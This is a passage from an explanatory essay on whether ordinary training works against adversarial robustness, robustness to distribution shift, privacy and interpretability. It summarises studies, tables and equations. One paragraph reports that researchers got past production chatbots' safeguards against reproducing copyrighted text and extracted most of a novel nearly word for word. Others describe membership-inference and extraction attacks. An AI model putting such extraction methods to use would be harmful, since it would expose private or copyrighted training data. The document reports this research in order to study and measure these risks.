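On a thousand ordinary examples, the fragile rule makes about one mistake and the robust rule about fifty. The ordinary risk counts only these mistakes, so it is lower for the fragile rule. Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the hinge loss leads to the same choice. If $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, the linear classifier that minimises the expected hinge loss has more than 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary examples and less than 1 per cent under attack.

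Combining the features differently would not avoid the problem. If an input's strong feature is $+1$ but its weak features average $-0.03$, then without an attacker its label is almost certainly $-1$ and the strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5 per cent of the examples labelled $-1$. An attacker can produce the same kind of input from the 95 per cent of examples labelled $+1$ whose strong feature is right. A classifier has to give both kinds of case the same label, and the attacked cases outnumber the natural ones by 19 to 1. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $e$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is ordinarily right 99 per cent of the time can be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack, and one that is ordinarily right 96 per cent of the time can be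 right at most 76 per cent. More data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution.

### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same structure in real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is positive, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed change to each input. In the artificial task above, an attack lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84. It lowers each weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to $-0.03$, so the weak features are useful but non-robust. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, an ordinary loss makes "no distinction" between robust and non-robust features, and it rewards a classifier for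 using both.

To test whether non-robust features could support accurate predictions in photographs, the researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, and changed its pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier's answer became "cat". They then labelled the picture as a cat. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, who still sees a dog. They trained a new classifier on these altered pictures alone and tested it on untouched photographs with the correct labels. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

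| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with the new category chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with each category always changed to the same other one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its visible features point to the wrong answer. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats. The new classifiers must have learned something else that also occurs in ordinary photographs. In a follow-up, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations had leaked a little robust information into the random version, but this leak can hardly explain the result in the last row.

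In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to build a training set that kept mainly the features this model relied on. A classifier trained on that set with an ordinary loss did well on both ordinary and attacked photographs. So an ordinary loss can lead to a robust model if other features in the data do little to reduce that loss.

Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. A retrained copy may not have the same blind spots, so these look more like a result of training ignoring robustness than working against it. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes, which suggests that the conflict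 is also common in practice. On the study's fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy is about a third the size of that needed at 60 per cent.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang and colleagues argue that real images don't resemble the artificial task, where the normal distributions overlap and the same input can belong to either label. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different categories differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. Three other data sets also had gaps at least three times the size of a typical attack, once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and noisy images.

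Such gaps imply that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose that any two possible images from different categories are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier answers with the category of the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by less than $r$, the result is still within $r$ of the original picture and more than $r$ from any possible image in another category, so the answer remains "cat".

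Nobody has images of every possible cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that, with a limited sample, an unfamiliar cat may be far from every dog in the data and even further from every cat. The proof therefore shows that a good rule exists, but not that anyone can learn it from the available images.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation. A network they trained against attacks correctly classified 93 per cent of attacked training images but only 44 per cent of attacked test images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap on photographs of house numbers. It raised ordinary accuracy from 91.7 to 93.1 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.2 to 57.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved ordinary accuracy but not accuracy under attack.

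Tsipras and colleagues have evidence that a shortage of data doesn't fully explain why training against attacks lowers ordinary accuracy. When they had few training images, this training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added images, the improvement shrank, and eventually the training reduced accuracy. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, we would expect more images to make the reduction smaller. They also note that even where a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may still get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose it without those features.

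### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts the missing preference into the objective by minimising the robust risk on the training data. Finding the exact worst change to every image would take too long, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a common recipe for CIFAR-10:

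1. Take a training image and add a small random change, with no pixel value moving by more than $8/255$.
2. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by $2/255$ in the harmful direction, and pull back any that have gone beyond the limit of $8/255$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten moves.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, and go on to the next images.

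The attack can change a pixel's brightness by up to 8 out of 255, so a pixel at 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack must be recomputed as the parameters change, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Many developers use TRADES, a version of the loss with a setting for the balance between ordinary and robust performance.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, this change of objective is enough to make the classifier robust. The linear classifier that minimises the adversarial version of the hinge loss relies on the strong feature and is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack. Its accuracy without an attack is almost five points lower than with ordinary training.

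Real image models show a similar loss of accuracy when trained for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. RobustBench tests every model with the same set of strong attacks to help catch defences that only appear to work. The table compares the accuracy of the most robust model on each data set with that of the best ordinary model of any design.

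| Data set | Largest change per pixel value | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some of the accuracy gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than the ordinary ones. No adversarially trained model on any data set beat its matched ordinary model by more than 0.4 points. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these figures may miss more recent progress.

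Scale is unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many CIFAR-10 training runs and used them to plan a larger run on 300 million synthetic images, which reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack. They estimated from the curves that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The curves level off near 90 per cent. In a small study, people also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original label. The robust risk still counts the original label as correct for those images, though a person would call it wrong, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

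Language models that accept images have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision answered questions about pictures less accurately when the researchers perturbed the pictures. Llama was less accurate on the original pictures, but its accuracy fell less. Text has no direct equivalent of a 3 per cent change in brightness, so it is harder to say which changes a robust text model should withstand. Bartoldson and colleagues note that several researchers doubt whether making large language models robust is practical, given the resources it takes for small images.

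### New hospitals, cameras and years

Ordinary training often helps with changes in data that are not designed to mislead a model, which include many of the changes that occur in use. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a changed source. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the points often lay very close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, $R^2$ was 0.996, where 1 means that every point is exactly on the line. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Models still lost accuracy on the new data, but those that did better on the familiar data also did better on the new data.

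This result may be compatible with the seemingly contradictory finding by D'Amour and colleagues that ordinary accuracy was little help in choosing a copy for corrupted images. Their copies were almost equally accurate, whereas Miller's models ranged from simple classical methods to large networks. Results can follow a line across such a wide range even if models of similar ordinary accuracy vary in robustness.

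Miller and colleagues also found cases where accuracy on familiar data did not clearly predict accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, models with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at a new one. Training for accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not favour the models that also worked at the new one.

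*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) then reported signs of conflict in the same data. The researchers took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with different seeds and for different lengths of time. Within most of the ten resulting groups, models with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern vanished when the researchers pooled the groups and kept only one length of training, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. They found inverse relationships to some degree in four of five other data sets.

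Averaging over all the test data can also hide a conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system outside the training data. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more accurate on the new images as a whole (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers then searched for the subset of new images where this correlation was most negative, and found one of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, where it was $-0.60$. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

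A search like this is bound to favour negative correlations, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets it found on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the result doesn't simply reflect hard cases. The subsets found by the search covered about half the data for a set of online comments, but only 6 per cent for one set of drawings.

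The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data seems to depend on whether a pattern that helped in training becomes misleading. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests show the two rising together because they leave the harmful patterns unchanged. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relationship.

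*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured this trade-off in text classification by comparing ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that discourages a model from using features whose link to the label varies between sources of data. Across nine combinations of data set and misleading pattern, the method scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower than ordinary training on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the researchers reversed the pattern.

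### Indifference, conflict and the choice of a model

Ordinary training may ignore robustness to small perturbations or work against it, depending on which classifiers we compare. If Yang and colleagues are right about the gaps between categories, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust, and it scores the same on ordinary accuracy as a perfectly accurate but fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial case of this kind in which many rules are perfectly accurate, standard losses lead to a fragile one, and adversarial training finds one that is also robust. But among the image classifiers that developers can train today, accuracy and robustness conflict, because non-robust features carry real information about the labels and models that do without them almost always score lower on ordinary images.

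For natural shifts, the answer depends on the data. Ordinary training improves robustness where accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on the original distribution, as it does along Miller's line. It does not favour any of the tissue classifiers that tie at 95 per cent over the others. It works against robustness when a pattern that helps on the training data reverses after the shift. Teney and colleagues call this last case misspecification, to distinguish it from underspecification.

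The two cases call for different remedies. If the tissue classifiers have equal held-out accuracy, a hospital can test them on a few hundred of its own labelled images and keep the best one without losing ordinary accuracy. If the objective conflicts with robustness, the model the hospital needs has lower held-out accuracy, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version, as is usual, will discard it before the hospital can test it.

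## Does ordinary training ignore privacy or work against it?

Image models that withstand attacks usually give up some held-out accuracy. A model that keeps its training data private is at a disadvantage even on the training data. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The random number is 281265017" once. A language model that predicts one character at a time, and hasn't stored the number, can do no better than give each digit a probability of one in ten. Its cross-entropy loss on the nine digits is then

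$$-\ln\left(10^{-9}\right) = 9 \times \ln 10 \approx 20.7$$

A model that has stored the number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.09 on the number. In a text of five million characters, this lowers the average training loss by about 0.000004. The gain is tiny, but storing the number need not make any other prediction in the text worse, so minimizing the training loss works against privacy for a secret like this. The held-out loss is the same whether or not the model stores the number, because unseen text doesn't contain it.

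Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added this sentence to a collection of financial news and trained a small network on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the network gave each one after the same words. The true number came first, and the second differed from it by one digit. The true number still came first when the researchers rounded the network's parameters to about a third of the size of the compressed text, which is too small to store the whole text.

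### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues call such planted secrets canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. To measure how far a model has memorised a canary, they rank it among all the candidates that could have stood in its place:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For nine random digits there are $10^9$ candidates, and $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$.

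| Rank of the true number | log₂ of the rank | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 28.9 | 1.0 |

A number that was not in the training data has a random rank, so half the time its exposure is below 1. An exposure of 10 puts the number in the top thousandth of the candidates. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this formula for fine-tuned language models because it can detect slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the secret.

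Carlini and colleagues found that too much training was not the cause of the memorisation. On a small sample of the news text, held-out loss was lowest after ten passes through the data, and exposure peaked at the same point before falling slightly. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, did not stop the memorisation.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to leakage. Two training strategies produced models with almost identical accuracy, but one memorised a canary far more strongly than the other. A developer who measured exposure could have chosen the more private model with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy alone would not have identified it.

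The amount of other training data also matters. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences. A canary that occurred once had negligible exposure, and one that occurred 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10.

### When accuracy depends on rare examples

Random digits are useless for predicting anything else. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising other rare examples can be necessary for the best held-out accuracy. He measures how far training has memorised the label of example $i$ by comparing models trained with and without it:

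$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in the data}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

If networks label an odd photograph of a bus correctly in 95 per cent of the training runs that include it and 15 per cent of the runs that leave it out, the photograph's score is 0.8.

Many data sets have a "long tail", with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. A set of 50,000 photographs might contain a single bus seen from above. If one photograph in 50,000 shows such a view, remembering the label will help about once in the next 50,000 photographs. If only one in a hundred million does, it will almost never help. We can't tell from a single picture which is the case. Remembering a useless label barely affects accuracy, whereas ignoring a useful one causes errors, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both kinds, including labels that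 may be wrong, provided they are more likely to be right than any alternative.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, in which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the training examples, or 8,500, are then the only ones of their kind. Each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/50{,}000$ to its expected error rate. A model that guesses among ten categories gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds

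$$0.9 \times 8{,}500 \times \frac{0.47}{50{,}000} \approx 0.07$$

or seven percentage points, to a lowest possible error rate of about 15 per cent.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on random selections of 70 per cent of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with the others. About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised images were therefore useful, although the difference of 0.8 points is modest.

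Individual pairs of training and test images provided more direct evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9 per cent of the total, that networks recognised noticeably more often after training on a particular memorised image. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had this effect. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Memorisation mattered far less for handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs.

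A memorised label may reveal little about anyone. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to the content of the examples. In one of the paper's tasks, each example is a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to a group. Some features are the same for every example in a group, and the rest are random.

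Suppose there are 1,000 features, and each group fixes 300 of them. A learner that has seen only one member of a group can't tell which 300 matter. If it stores all 1,000, a new member of the group will match the stored example on about 650 features, and a member of another group will match on about 500, give or take 16. If it stores only 100 features, the expected matches are 65 and 50, give or take 5. If there are a thousand other groups, a member of at least one will probably match just as well by chance. The learner therefore needs to keep a large part of the example, most of which is irrelevant.

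Brown and colleagues prove that in such tasks every learner with near-optimal accuracy must store a fixed share of the information in its data. With more examples of each group, a learner can see which features vary and drop them, so it needs to memorise less. The proof assumes that the groups are unrelated, a considerable simplification for language or photographs. It also doesn't show that an attacker could retrieve the stored details, although the researchers did recover examples from simple networks trained on artificial data. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far these results apply to typical data, and memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

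### Can cleaner data prevent it?

If models memorise mainly because their data contain many copies of the same text, removing the copies should solve most of the problem. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It measures memorisation by counting the bits a model saves in describing a particular passage, beyond those a good general model of the text would save. If a model can do arithmetic, for example, producing the value of $2^{100}$ does not count as memorisation.

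Morris and colleagues first trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. It could not have memorised most of that text, but 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 7,000 novels of half a megabyte each. The rate also depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels.

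On real text, the models memorised less of each passage as the data outgrew their capacity. Once the data set was large and free of duplicates, they completed unseen passages about as often as passages from the training data, so general knowledge of language could explain all the apparent recall. But these results are averages over 64-token passages, and a model could still have memorised a few of them word for word.

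Membership inference is a more limited attack than extracting a full copy of a training record. The attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. For a hospital's model, this could reveal that someone was a patient there. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with introducing the idea, which they did by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the record. A simpler version treats an unusually low loss on the record as a sign that it was in the training data.

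Comparing the model with other models strengthens the attack but requires a great deal of training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, to test this attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured the chance that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The attack scored between about 0.55 and 0.70 on models trained on a single pass through their data, as is common in large training runs. The model with a billion parameters was among the hardest to attack.

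For a model with 44 million parameters, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the data and trained the model on it twice. Some earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies took their unseen examples from text written after the model was trained, so the attacks could succeed by telling old text from new.

Low average scores don't show that every passage is safe. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack identified a passage as training data and how easily the model reproduced it.

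### Whole books in language models

Early research on reproduced text dealt with shorter passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this work recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences from language models, some of them rare and sensitive. Hooker's slides cite 2021 work by Carlini and colleagues as an example of private text leaking through memorisation. Later studies found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger and when passages occur more often in the data.

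*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and an average over all 200 books would have hidden this.

Models that companies offer to the public have safeguards against reproducing such text, but these don't always work. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. These figures come from single runs with different settings, so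 they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

A model can reproduce a passage it hasn't memorised, since some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. The language model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8 per cent of comparable unseen ones. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

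The same comparison can also reveal memorisation that no user would notice. Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen 50-token passages from books such low probabilities that a probability as small as $10^{-27}$ could be evidence of memorisation, even though nobody could obtain a passage that unlikely by repeatedly asking for it.

Cleaning the data should therefore prevent much of the word-for-word copying, but not all memorisation. The results of Morris and Hayes suggest that a typical passage leaves little trace if a large model reads it once. Famous novels probably occur many times in the data, at least in part, so the findings on books fit this explanation too. But removing duplicates does not protect the examples in Feldman's argument, which occur only once. Filters can also miss secrets, as Carlini and colleagues found when they tried to detect them automatically.

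So whether ordinary training works against privacy depends on what the model would have to forget. Forgetting a random number doesn't change held-out accuracy, but forgetting the only example of a rare kind lowers it if the held-out data contains more of that kind. Brown and colleagues point out that these unique examples from small groups are also the most likely to be sensitive.

### What differential privacy guarantees

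To limit the effect of any one example, differential privacy compares two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one example. A training procedure $A$ that involves some randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so if an outcome has a probability of 1 per cent without your record, adding the record can raise it to at most 7.4 per cent, plus the tiny $\delta$. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. Developers can obtain it by changing the training steps without changing the loss formula.

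The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, each gradient being the change in the parameters that would most quickly raise the loss on that example, and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD alters this in two places:

1. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
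2. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and only then divides by the batch size $B$ and updates the parameters.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

A training example that contains a surprising secret may have a gradient of length 50. Clipping at $C = 10$ multiplies that gradient by 0.2, so the example has no more influence than many ordinary ones, and the noise helps hide what remains. The model still learns a pattern shared by thousands of examples because their gradients add up. Private training needs very large batches because the noise is then smaller relative to the summed gradients.

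Carlini and colleagues trained their small network in this way with one canary in the text. (They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so it can slightly exceed the true maximum of 29.9.)

| Privacy setting | Held-out loss | Exposure of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| $\varepsilon = 10^9$ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| $\varepsilon = 89$ | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| $\varepsilon = 5.26$ | 1.41 | 1.8 |
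| $\varepsilon = 0.65$ | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Clipping and a trace of noise were enough to hide this canary, even though an $\varepsilon$ of a billion provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. A developer can therefore pass such a test with very little noise, but guaranteeing privacy against every possible attack requires much more.

Feldman's argument explains part of the accuracy lost to private training. Suppose a private model trained on the rest of the data would have a one-in-ten chance of labeling a rare example correctly. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that example to the training data can raise the chance to at most $e \times 0.1 \approx 0.27$, plus $\delta$. An ordinary model can memorize the label.

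### What privacy costs a language model

*VaultGemma* (2025), which has a billion parameters, was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy throughout when Google released it. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each training step used about 518,000 sequences. Google checked about a million training samples and found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without this protection had memorised a detectable amount.

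The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Private training doesn't explain all of it, because VaultGemma also used the older training recipe of Gemma 2. The guarantee covers only single sequences, and some documents appear in the data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon = 14$, a factor of $e^{14}$ or about 1.2 million, so private information that many documents repeat has little formal protection.

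The low trivia score fits the long-tail argument, since many facts are rare. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this tradeoff more directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and counted how many of its statements the real articles supported.

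| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning removed most of the improvement, and on AI topics the stricter setting removed all of it. The differences from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant except at $\varepsilon = 16$ on AI topics. The private models produced false statements instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. VaultGemma also produced more false statements than ordinary Gemma models.

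Theory is more encouraging about the long run. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two idealised language-learning tasks, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy need not make errors fall more slowly as data grow. Privacy can still increase errors substantially today, because many facts appear only once or twice in a model's limited training data.

The loss may not reflect the errors that private training adds to a model's writing. On the science topics, the private models of Ramesh and colleagues often had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones, meaning they predicted the text of real articles better, but the articles they generated contained more errors.

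## Does ordinary training ignore interpretability or work against it?

Robustness and privacy both have standard definitions that a developer can calculate with. Interpretability has none, partly because it depends on the reader.

Even the size of a model is ambiguous. A decision tree that applies ten yes-or-no tests to every patient can have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ endpoints. A doctor can follow one patient's path in a minute, but a regulator checking the whole tree has 1,024 paths to read. Small models can mislead too. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. A reader who sees only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

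Researchers therefore choose a measure of interpretability that suits one kind of model, such as the number of rules in a list or the number of connections that produce one behaviour. They have to judge separately for each measure whether training works against interpretability.

### Three rules and 130 questions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of arrests). Rudin writes that simple models often do about as well on such data as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, if the analyst prepares the data well.

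Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
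3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, across ten test sets, rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Both figures varied by almost two points between test sets, so the half-point difference is little evidence that CORELS is more accurate.

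CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, the setting in that comparison, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least five more predictions in a thousand. The number of rules is a reasonable stand-in for interpretability here, because judges can read a short list. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

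COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that, on the paper's data, COMPAS was 65 per cent accurate and logistic regression was 68 per cent accurate. But logistic regression is itself a simple model, so this result also supports Rudin.

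A complicated model can have drawbacks that its test accuracy doesn't measure. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, the chance of at least one error among 130 answers is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent. For a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences, it is about 3 per cent. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding the models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

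On data like these, simple and complicated models can have nearly the same loss. The Rashomon set contains both, so someone has to look for the simple ones.

The argument weakens as data sets get larger and their columns less meaningful. Even for tables, *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) reports that collections of many decision trees consistently rank highest in large comparisons, and that TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network, leads on small and medium-sized data sets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models, which add up a separate effect for each column, remain competitive with neural networks on small tables. Decision trees fall behind neural networks on very large data sets with poorly defined features.

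Photographs are an extreme case. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, so nobody can write three rules about pixels that recognise a dog. Hooker's 2021 lecture slides recount that before 2012, researchers designed image features by hand, which were easy to interpret but worked well on only a few narrow tasks. Then AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, but argues that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

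### Two features in one neuron

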